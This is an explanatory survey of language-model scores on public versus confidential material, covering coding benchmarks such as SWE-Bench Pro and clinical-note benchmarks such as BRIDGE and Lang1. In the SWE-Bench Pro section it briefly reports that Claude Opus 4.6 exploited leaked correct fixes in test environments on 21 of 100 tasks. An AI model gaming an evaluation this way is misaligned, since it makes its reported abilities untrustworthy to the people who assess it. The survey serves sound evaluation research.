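OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to draw out details they could only have learned in training. All three models produced such details for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the original fix word for word. GPT-5.2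 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting that the description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 stated in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

Estimates of how common contamination is across benchmarks are much weaker. Knowles (2026), in *Language model benchmarks widely 'contaminated', study finds*, reports a contamination rate of 57.3% across 17 models and 18 public benchmarks. The figure comes from NE2NE, a company that sells automation tools. It tested whether models could fill in missing words in the benchmark questions. A good model can often guess a missing word in a question it has never seen, so the true rate may be lower.

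A better check is to write new questions of the same kind and keep them private. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, did this with GSM1k, a counterpart to the public school-maths benchmark GSM8k. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, one aim was to show that some well-known models were overfitted to GSM8k, meaning they did better on its questions than on similar new ones. School maths is equally familiar to a model whether or not a particular question is public, so if two such sets are well matched, a gap in scores points to contamination rather than an unfamiliar genre.

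### Harder tasks and unreliable marking

A model may score low on confidential documents because the tasks are harder. A published case report is a few pages long and has a clear diagnosis, while a patient's hospital record can be hundreds of pages long and contain no clear diagnosis. Length alone can lower a score, because the model is more likely to miss the relevant line in a longer document.

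The labels may also follow local habits. One hospital's coders might record "suspected pneumonia" as pneumonia, and another's might not. A model that has to guess the rule will get some of these cases wrong however well it understands the notes. A metric that requires an exact match can also lower the score, because it marks "salbutamol, two puffs" wrong when the reference answer is "2 puffs salbutamol".

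Reference answers can be wrong too. If 5% of them are wrong in the public set and 20% in the confidential set, even a flawless model will score only about 95 on the public set and 80 on the confidential set.

Such errors are common even in benchmarks that experts have checked. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and reports that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that wasn't in the description, so they rejected any working fix that used another name.

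In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish the results of its audits and leak checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. Confidential tests are harder to audit because outsiders cannot read the questions, so errors in them are more likely to remain and lower the score.

### Designs that separate the causes

The most direct method is to compare the model's scores on matched public and confidential tasks. Researchers choose documents of similar length, ask the same questions about both sets, and have the same people write and check the reference answers. They also need to run the model the same way on both sets. For programming tasks, that includes using the same scaffold (also called a harness), the software that lets a model open files and run commands. Epoch AI, a research group, considers the scaffold as important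 to SWE-bench Verified scores as the model itself. Researchers can also give both tests to experts. If doctors also score 20 points lower on notes than on case reports, the notes are probably harder for anyone.

Close matches are hard to find, so another approach is to start from one document and change a single property. A researcher could take a published case report and rewrite it in ward shorthand, changing nothing else. Any drop in the score then comes from the shorthand. Experiments on SAP's business databases have varied table width and the share of empty cells in this way. But real confidential documents differ from public ones in many respects at once, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects.

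Adding a few worked examples to the prompt tests whether the model doesn't know the labeling convention. This improved scores in BRIDGE, a benchmark of clinical text. If five examples remove most of a gap, the model could evidently interpret the documents and mainly needed to see how to label them. The result is less clear when the examples are full notes, because they also show the model what such notes look like.

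Researchers can test whether a model lacks local knowledge by supplying the missing facts, as Wu and Xiao did when they gave DeepSeek the definitions it lacked. To use this test to explain a gap between scores on confidential and public documents, researchers should also add equally helpful notes to the public questions. Otherwise they can't tell how much of the improvement would have happened on any text.

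Unlike these designs, a direct test changes what the model has trained on. Researchers take two copies of a model, give one in-domain pretraining (training to predict words in documents of the type it will later handle), and then fine-tune both on the same task examples. Both copies learn the same labels and answer format from the fine-tuning, so the extra pretraining is the main difference between them. Jiang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Lang1, a model trained partly on hospital notes.

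### A worked example

Suppose a base model scores 90 on public text and 60 on notes from one hospital, Hospital A. An adapted model, with in-domain pretraining on other notes from Hospital A and the same fine-tuning, scores 89 and 75. The reduction in the gap is

$$(90-60)-(89-75) = 30-14 = 16.$$

Adaptation narrowed the gap by 16 points. The model's score on the notes rose by 15 points, and its public score fell by one.

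The adapted model has learned about Hospital A as well as about clinical notes, so unfamiliarity with clinical notes may explain only part of the base model's 16-point deficit. The adapted model may have learned the hospital's ward names, its templates and the drugs its doctors prefer. If the same patients appear in the training notes and the test notes, some of the answers may even have been in its training data, because doctors often copy text from one note to the next.

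Control training can separate these effects. The researchers train more copies of the base model on the same amount of extra text from other sources, then fine-tune and test every copy in the same way. The two middle rows below are invented examples of possible results.

| Extra pretraining | Public text | Hospital A's notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Public medical text | 89 | 62 | 27 |
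| Notes from other hospitals | 89 | 70 | 19 |
| Notes from Hospital A | 89 | 75 | 14 |

With these figures, 3 of the 16 points come from extra training on medical text of any kind, 8 from familiarity with the genre, and 5 from knowledge of Hospital A. A company that wants to sell a model to many hospitals should care about the 8, while Hospital A benefits from all 16. The split is approximate because hospitals that use the same record software share templates. Testing every copy on documents from a hospital that supplied no training text would be a useful further check.

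The remaining 14 points are harder to interpret. They may reflect difficult tasks or wrong reference answers, but the extra pretraining may also have been too short or of the wrong kind. *To See is Not to Master* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use private software libraries, shows how much the kind of training matters. On one library, the small model Qwen-7B solved 16% of tasks at the first attempt. Fine-tuning on the library's source code cut this to 2%, while fine-tuning on artificial examples of how to use the library raised it to 36%. Researchers who had tried only the source code might have concluded that missing training data was not the problem.

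### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is the largest published comparison of similar tasks on public and private material. Unlike the other material in this field, source code is plentiful in training data as a genre. A model working on a startup's private code lacks only training on that particular project, so the benchmark provides little evidence about what happens when a whole genre is missing.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, each of which holds a project's code and change history.

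| Set | Repositories | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 | 731 | Open-source projects; tasks published |
| Held-out | 12 | 858 | Open-source projects; tasks kept private |
| Commercial | 18 | 276 | Startups' private code, bought by Scale AI |

Each task comes from two consecutive versions of a project, where the second fixed a fault or added a feature. The model gets the earlier version and has to produce the change. It passes if the new tests succeed and the old ones still do. People rewrote each task's description, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests look for. The builders excluded changes of only a few lines, and the average solution changes 107 lines in four files.

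Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences for the open-source sets. These licences generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but the deterrent is only legal, because the code is still on the public web. When OpenAI probed models for knowledge of the benchmark, it found some contamination, though much rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

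### Scores on public and private code

A fair comparison has to use runs with the same limits. According to Scale AI, the paper's original tests allowed each model $2 and 50 turns per task, while later runs removed the cost limit and allowed 250 turns. Under the original limits, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on public code and 9.1% on the startups' code, a gap of 8.5 points. Using its 42.7% score on public code from a later run instead would inflate the gap to 33.6 points.

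The latest scores on both sets come from a list that Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, compiled from Scale's leaderboards in September 2026. The public scores agree with those on the benchmark's own page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The table includes only 2026 models that Scale ran with the same scaffold on both sets.

| Model | Tested | Public code | Startups' code | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
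|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 1.9 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 1.5 |
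| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The odds ratio is there because gaps in points are hard to compare when scores have risen so much. GPT-4o could not have had a gap of more than 4.9 points, since that was its whole public score. If $p$ is the share of public tasks that a model solves and $q$ the share of private ones, then

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

A value of 1 means no gap, and 2 means that the odds of solving a task are twice as high on public code.

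The gap has not clearly narrowed. It grew from 10 points to nearly 16 for OpenAI's best model in the table, though the odds ratio stayed the same. Claude Opus's gap stayed at about 5 points, and its odds ratio fell only slightly. Over the same period, the best score on the startups' code almost tripled, from 17.8% to 51.5%, so models can evidently get much better at private code without the gap closing.

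The gaps are also imprecise. Combining the confidence intervals that Morph lists gives a margin of error of six or seven points on each 2026 gap, so the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 could be zero. The true margins are probably wider, because tasks from the same repository tend to resemble each other.

The comparison doesn't include the leading models of late 2026. Morph lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the benchmark, but Anthropic reported that figure using its own scaffold, and there is no matching score on the startups' code.

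Some of the public scores may also be inflated by a leak at test time. Morph describes a user's report from March 2026 that the test environments contained each project's full history, including the correct fix. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. The leak affected mini-swe-agent, the scaffold behind the four 2026 rows, and its maintainers fixed it within a week. Scale has not said which version produced its scores. The leak would widen the gap only if it was worse on the public set, and there is no published evidence either way. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in one setup, which avoids differences between developers' scaffolds, but it covers only the public set.

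### Is the private code simply harder?

Private programming tasks are probably harder in general than public ones. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) compared a company's own Java projects with a public benchmark. The company's fixes were significantly larger, and its bug descriptions were shorter and often lacked detail. The paper attributes part of the difference to the quality filters that public benchmarks apply.

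This should affect SWE-Bench Pro less, since people rewrote the descriptions in both sets. But small differences in the rewriting could still change scores a lot. When Deng and colleagues removed the added requirements and function names from the public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. That drop, which came entirely from the wording of the task, is larger than any gap in the table.

The choice of projects could also produce the gap. On some public repositories every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half. With so much variation, 11 public projects and 18 private ones could easily differ by ten points by chance. Models also did better on Python and Go than on JavaScript and TypeScript, so a different mix of languages would change the average. The selection rules also differed slightly. Deng and colleagues say that each repository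 supplied at least 50 tasks, but the startups' repositories average only 15. To avoid leaking the startups' code, they ran all detailed analysis on the public set, so the paper doesn't compare the difficulty of the public and private tasks.

Faulty tasks could also cause a low score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation of the benchmark. In one task, the description showed a line that began with one space, but the hidden test required two. No outside group has done an equivalent audit of the startups' tasks. A model that solved 85% of sound tasks and no broken ones would score about 60% if 30% of the tasks were broken, and about 47% if 45% were. That 13-point difference would be enough to produce most of GPT-5.4's gap.

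The held-out set could settle part of the question because its tasks are unpublished but come from public projects. If models did as well on it as on the public set, contamination by the benchmark's own tasks would be an unlikely cause of the gap. If they did as badly as on the startups' code, missing training data would seem a less likely cause, because the held-out projects are on the web. Scale Labs says it will not publish these results on its public leaderboards.

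Two newer benchmarks include more recent models, but they are too different to measure the gap between private and public code. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) reports results on ten tasks from companies' private code. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested models on 100 new tasks that engineers wrote for public projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8% on the private tasks and 63.7% on the public ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 38.8% and 46.5%. The difference is about 30 points for Astra and 8 for Fable, and the order of the two models reverses. Real-SWE counts only complete solutions and runs each model in its own scaffold, while ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit and uses one platform for all models. Pigott also chose tasks that current models found difficult, and even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 67.3%. Choosing difficult tasks can therefore produce low scores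 on public code even when no training data is missing.

On this evidence, the models in the table probably do somewhat worse on the startups' tasks. Missing training data is a plausible cause, but no one has isolated its effect. The control training from the hospital example would test this better. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on a startup's code from before the tested changes, and another copy on the same amount of code from other startups. If only the first copy improved on that startup's tasks, the likely reason would be its knowledge of that project.

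## Clinical notes

A medical exam question contains everything needed to answer it. It typically describes a patient in a paragraph of full sentences, gives the relevant test results, and offers four or five answers, only one of them correct. A journal article is longer and has no answer key, but its authors and editors have worked to make it clear to strangers.

Doctors write clinical notes to record what happened and to tell colleagues what to do next, often in a hurry and partly from a template. A note may list a drug the patient stopped taking a year ago, because someone copied the list from an older note. It may give no diagnosis because nobody has made one yet, and the deciding evidence may be in a scan report from the next day. A model working from these records has to judge which entries are out of date and which of two contradictory entries to trust, usually without a list of possible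 answers.

Few tests of medical AI use clinical notes. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui et al., 2025) cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations used data from real patients' electronic health records. About 64% covered only licensing exams and diagnosis.

### What exam scores predict

The best models now beat experts on some medical exams. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions. On MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US licensing exam, the strongest model scored 94.7%, against 87% for human experts. It led only marginally on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, and scored below the experts' 90% on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

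Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, examined whether such scores track clinical ability. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies, each of which compared at least three models on a clinical task. MedQA predicted clinical results best, with a rank correlation of 0.59 (1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated). Medical question sets correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.79 on average. MedQA scores predicted results on diagnosis and treatment fairly well, but were much weaker predictors for communication with patients and for information extraction (finding specified facts in a text), which is the closest of these tasks to working with notes.

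The figure of 0.59 probably overstates how well exams predict performance on notes. Of the results that Kim and Yoon counted as clinical, 39% came from short invented or edited cases, 23% from quizzes and 16% from specialists' board exams. Two-thirds used multiple-choice questions, so the study partly compares exams with other exams. But noise lowers the figure, because the average task had results for only 3.6 models. With three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

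### BRIDGE

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test on real clinical text. It draws on 59 existing datasets and has 87 tasks in nine languages: 35 in English, 16 in Chinese, 14 in Spanish, and the rest in Japanese, German, Russian, French, Norwegian and Portuguese. The version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026 covers 95 models. The researchers ran every model on every task in three ways: zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompt), with five worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step.

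Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best zero-shot score on BRIDGE, 44.8 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o with 44.2 each. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the benchmark, reported in its press release *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* that the highest-performing model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE. In the paper, DeepSeek-R1 scored the 92, so the press release combines two models' results. This makes little difference, because DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.6 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash on BRIDGE.

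The percentage sign has caused more confusion. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) took 44.8% to mean that the best model "handled fewer than half of the benchmark's clinical tasks". In fact the overall score is an average,

$$S = \frac{1}{87}\sum_{t=1}^{87} m_t,$$

where $m_t$ is the model's score on task $t$ by whichever metric suits that task. The metrics differ a great deal in how hard it is to score highly.

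| Type of task | Main metric | Best zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Finding mentions of diseases, drugs and tests | F1 | 49.4 |
| Rating how similar two texts are | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarising | Word overlap | 34.7 |
| Finding events and their details | F1 | 31.8 |
| Answering questions | Word overlap | 18.4 |
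| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

Word overlap here is measured with ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose a patient asks how to take a tablet, and the reference answer is "Take it after meals". A model that replies "Have something to eat before each dose" gives the same advice but scores zero. Two good doctors answering the same patient would score far below 100 against each other. Wu and colleagues have no human scores and call for a human baseline in future work, so nobody can yet tell how far 44.8 is from an expert's score.

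BRIDGE also tests models only partly on confidential documents. Nineteen of its tasks use online consultations between patients and doctors. The other 68 use EHR notes or clinical case reports. Wu and colleagues count these two types together, although doctors write case reports for publication. All the data is public or available on request, so models could have trained on some of it.

To check whether the models had trained on the test samples, the researchers cut each sample off at five points and asked each model to predict the next five tokens. They flagged a sample if the model got all five tokens right at three or more points. Most tasks appeared clean. The check would detect a model that had memorised a text, but probably not one that had trained on it only once.

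For these reasons, the difference between 92 and 44.8 doesn't measure a performance gap between comparable public and confidential material. The exam and BRIDGE differ in task, language and metric as well as text. Two tasks within BRIDGE, MedNLI and RuMedNLI, are much better matched. MedNLI tests in English whether one clinical statement follows from another, and RuMedNLI is a complete Russian translation of it. Every model did better in English. Models train on far more English than Russian, so the result is consistent with less familiar text lowering scores even when the medical content stays the same, though translation errors could also contribute.

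### What worked examples change

Adding five randomly chosen worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 44.2 to 51.4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Telling the models to reason step by step helped only 11 of them, and only slightly.

Five examples teach a model very little medicine, but they show it how a dataset's annotators label text. One team might mark all of "severe pain in left knee" as the symptom, and another might mark only "pain". The examples helped substantially with finding entities and events, where such choices arise constantly. The low zero-shot scores are therefore at least partly due to labeling conventions that no model could have known in advance.

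The examples also show models the required format. When a model's answer was unusable, Wu and colleagues replaced it with a random label or treated it as blank, depending on the task. Several of the smaller and medically trained models often gave unusable answers. The score of one of them, OpenBioLLM-8B, rose from 14.2 to 33.1 with examples, but much of that gain may have come from following the format rather than from understanding clinical text better.

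Scores on medical coding stayed low, at about 15%, even with five examples. A coder assigns each diagnosis a code from a standard list, such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose American version has tens of thousands of codes. Five examples can show the format but only a few of the codes.

### Writing notes and coding them

On other benchmarks, models were also weak at coding but did well on other tasks involving notes. Bedi and colleagues listed 121 medical tasks with the help of 29 clinicians and covered them with 35 benchmarks. Fourteen of these are private, partly to keep them out of training data. The team tested nine models, the newest from early 2025, and put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

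| Category | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.61–0.76 |
| Help with medical research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

The models did best on a benchmark for extracting specific information from clinical notes. One of their worst results was on assigning billing codes to notes from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital collection. Both tasks use clinical notes, so unfamiliarity with the genre can't be the main reason for the difference.

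More recent models show a similar pattern. *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works* (Krishnan, 2026) reports on two benchmarks from the testing company Vals AI. In one, models write a note from a consultation transcript. GPT-5.1 came first with 88%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87%. In the other, models assign ICD codes to de-identified patient records. Gemini 3 Flash led with 56%, and most of the leading models scored between 49% and 53%.

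Krishnan attributes models' weaker performance in coding to the nature of the work. Writing a note means selecting and organising information that is already in the transcript. Coding has strict rules about which of several similar codes applies and which condition takes precedence. The rules and the list of codes are public, but professional coders' decisions on real records mostly are not, so a model may have trained on the coding manual but on few examples of its use. Missing data could explain some of the weakness in coding, but neither benchmark tests this.

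Grading probably also widens the gap between writing and coding scores, because a note can earn partial credit for each item on a checklist, while a code is either right or wrong. In MedHELM, a jury of three language models graded free-text answers. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.43). But the comparison used only 56 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury ran from 0.10 to 0.69, so the high scores for writing are less certain than the low scores for coding.

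Models face further difficulties when they have to find information in a record system themselves. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, describes MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks in a simulated electronic health record system containing data from Stanford Hospital. The best model in the review completed about 70% of the tasks. Some failures may come from operating the system rather than interpreting the records.

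### Predicting what will happen to patients

Hospitals also want predictions, such as which patients are likely to return soon after going home. Jiang and colleagues built ReMedE, a benchmark of such tasks, from 668,331 notes at NYU Langone Health, a group of hospitals in New York. The notes have stayed inside the group.

| Prediction | Starting point | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Discharge note | About 11% |
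| Death in hospital | Admission note | About 2% |
| An insurer rejects the claim | Admission note | 12–14% |
| Length of stay, in four bands | Admission note | – |
| Burden of chronic illness, in five bands | Admission note | – |

The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. They predicted deaths well zero-shot, with an AUROC of up to 94.2%, possibly because admission notes usually make it clear how ill a patient is. On the other four tasks, their AUROCs ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%. Random guessing gives 50%, so the lowest score was worse than chance.

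The researchers trained a family of models called Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's records and 627 billion tokens of web text. They repeatedly tested the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions during pretraining. Scores on science questions and research abstracts rose steadily, but zero-shot scores on the hospital predictions stayed close to or below chance throughout, even though the training data included the hospital's records. Medical models that do well on exams also failed at these tasks without further training.

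Lang1 had trained on millions of clinical notes from the same hospitals but still could not make the predictions. A lack of clinical notes in the training data therefore can't be the only reason that general models fail at these predictions. In the summary of a talk in August 2025, Jiang and colleagues conjectured that the internet lacks the specialised knowledge that these tasks need. The later paper also suggests that learning to predict the next token does not teach a model how notes relate to outcomes. This explanation fits Lang1's failure better. An admission note does not mention that the patient's insurer later refused to pay, so a model could train on any number of such notes without learning which ones lead to rejected claims.

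Fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 on notes paired with what happened afterwards made it better than every zero-shot model on every task. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 1.7 points for predicting deaths to 23.7 points for predicting insurance denials. Much of this lead comes from training on labelled cases, which the zero-shot models didn't have.

A fairer comparison is with general models that had the same fine-tuning. Lang1 beat these by 3.6 to 6.8 points. One was Llama 3.2 1B, which is the same size as Lang1 and was trained on 9 trillion tokens of general text. Another was a 70-billion-parameter model, though the researchers had enough memory to adjust only a small part of it. Lang1's advantage was greatest when labelled cases were scarce.

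These few points are the best available estimate of how much pretraining on clinical notes helps with such tasks, but they may also reflect other differences between Lang1 and Llama, including Lang1's familiarity with NYU Langone in particular. A test on readmissions in MIMIC-III suggests that part of the benefit carries over to other hospitals. Lang1 again did better than Llama, and it scored only 1.2 points lower when fine-tuned on NYU's cases instead of MIMIC's. NYU had far more labelled cases, which may have made up for some of the difference between the hospitals.

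To avoid testing on notes the model had seen in training, the researchers used notes from 2024, after the end of Lang1's training data. They also found that the small overlap in patients between training and test sets did not inflate the results on readmissions. They cut each note off after 512 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of all the fine-tuned models. The average discharge note in the readmission data is about 1,000 words long, and instructions for after discharge often come near the end.

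Jiang and colleagues revised the paper in 2026, and in its summary they still conclude that hospitals need models with both in-domain pretraining and fine-tuning. That conclusion rests partly on tests of general models that are now well out of date. GPT-5 did well in Turtel and colleagues' study, which suggests that newer general models may do better, although that study used different questions. Training the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 cost roughly $180,000 in computing, so a hospital would want to know how much of its advantage over current models remains.

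### Diagnosis from emergency records

The strongest evidence that models can work with real notes comes from an emergency department in Boston. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two senior doctors on the records of 79 randomly selected patients. The model received the text of each record as it stood at three points: on arrival, after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and the two doctors each listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told who had written them, and in more than four-fifths of cases could not tell whether a list came from a doctor or the model.

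| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it. o1 led at every stage, and its lead was largest on arrival, when the record contained the least information. *Science* published the study in April 2026 with slightly different figures. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the published version has 76 cases, and on arrival o1 was right in 67.1% of them, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors. That is 51 patients for o1 and 38 to 42 for the doctors. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

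Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, concluded in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The study supports this broad conclusion for diagnosis. Unlike BRIDGE, it also compares the model with humans. The model's score in the sixties would look mediocre on BRIDGE's scale, but two experienced doctors working from the same records did worse.

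The same researchers also tested a model on published cases, which allows a rough comparison with the emergency records. An earlier version of o1 found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of 70 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while o1's best result on the emergency records was 79.7%. The journal chooses difficult cases but presents them fully and clearly, so it's hard to say which set should be easier. Memorisation does not seem to explain the higher score. On a larger set of 143 published cases, the model scored 79.8% on those published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference well within chance.

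It is also unclear whether o1 was unfamiliar with this hospital's notes. The patients came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, whose records make up MIMIC. If OpenAI's training data included MIMIC or material derived from it, o1 had an advantage that it wouldn't have at most hospitals. There is no evidence that the training data included either, but the same study at a hospital with no public records would be a better test of how o1 performs on notes missing from its training data.

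Brodeur and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They point out that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs help first, what to do immediately and where to send each patient, none of which the comparison measured. The model also worked only from text, while a doctor on duty can see and examine the patient.

Both tests used real notes, so the results may have been good in Boston and poor in New York because the tasks required different background knowledge. Diagnosis, the task in Boston, depends on medical knowledge that textbooks and journals explain at length, and the markers accepted any wording. Predicting a rejected insurance claim, as in New York, requires knowing how insurers have treated similar patients, and a model could learn very little about that from public text.

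### Medical models and general models

If missing clinical text were a serious handicap, models with extra medical training should do better than general ones, and in early studies they did. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with 345 million parameters, trained on clinical notes and then fine-tuned, substantially outperformed much larger general models that were given only worked examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that medical models did better than general LLaMA-2 models of the same sizes on every test of reasoning.

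Since then, general models have caught up with most medical ones and often overtaken them. The BRIDGE results include several pairs of related models, all tested zero-shot.

| Medical model | Score | Related general model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 41.0 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 41.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 40.8 | Gemma-3-27B | 39.9 |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 33.4 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 39.1 |
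| MeLLaMA-70B-chat | 32.3 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 20.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.0 |

Only MedGemma did better than its general-purpose relative, and by less than the margin of error. Some of the comparisons are uneven, because the larger UltraMedical model builds on Llama 3 and its general-purpose relative is the newer Llama 3.1. The comparison for the smaller UltraMedical model doesn't have this mismatch, yet that model still trailed its relative by nearly nine points.

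*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) also found that general models tended to beat medical ones, particularly at answering questions. Kim and Yoon found no substantial benefit from medical fine-tuning across the studies they collected. MedGemma is again a partial exception, because in *From Small to Large* its 27-billion-parameter version beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, on medical questions.

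These results are weaker evidence about confidential documents than they appear to be, because most of the medical models were trained mainly on public text. Wu and colleagues attribute the models' poor performance partly to outdated base models and partly to training data drawn mostly from biomedical literature rather than patient records. Fine-tuning mostly on exam questions may also make a model worse at following other instructions, which would explain why several medical models gave so many unusable answers.

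Pretraining on clinical notes clearly helped in only two studies, the one from 2023 and Lang1, and in both the researchers fine-tuned the model for its task. A hospital that has thousands of labelled cases and needs the same prediction every day may well benefit from such a model. BRIDGE suggests that a strong general model with a few worked examples is the safer choice for a hospital that has few labels and wants one model for many jobs.

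### The dispute over clinical assistants

A related argument concerns commercial products for doctors, such as the well-known OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (December 2025) reported that general models did better than such products in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. Spichak (2026) describes the heated debate that followed in *Generalist Versus Specialist*.

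The objections began before publication. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer found "fundamental flaws" in the first version's design, evaluation and conclusions. The reviewer accepted that the basic observation, that leading general models score highly on standard benchmarks, might be broadly correct, but disputed how much this reveals about tools that doctors use in practice.

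*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (June 2026) reached the opposite result. Experts judged answers to questions that had come up during clinical work and ranked OpenEvidence first. The two studies' results may be compatible. A product that looks up sources might gain little on exam-style questions, which a strong model can answer from memory, but do much better when a doctor needs an answer supported by evidence.

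The dispute has limited bearing on confidential documents. An assistant of this kind mainly needs the medical literature, most of which is public, and a doctor's typed question is much shorter and clearer than a patient's record. Even the best product for answering such questions could misinterpret a discharge summary.

### Results for current models

The models tested on real notes are much older than the ones hospitals can now buy. The Boston study used a model from December 2024. Wu and colleagues left out some models that already existed, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they could not run them in systems that met health-data privacy rules. Their online leaderboard had grown to 107 models by June 2026. The Vals AI results from February 2026 include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which have each had several successors since.

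*From Small to Large* appeared in November 2026, but it covers only exam-style questions and research abstracts. There appear to be no published scores on real clinical notes for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer general models have improved on most other work, so the older scores on notes probably understate what current models can do. The difference is probably smallest on tasks that depend on one hospital's coding habits.

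## Company databases and internal records

Companies keep much of their confidential information in databases rather than in prose. A database is a collection of tables. Each row describes one item, such as an invoice, and each column holds one fact about it, such as the amount. Researchers have mostly used two tasks to test language models on company tables.

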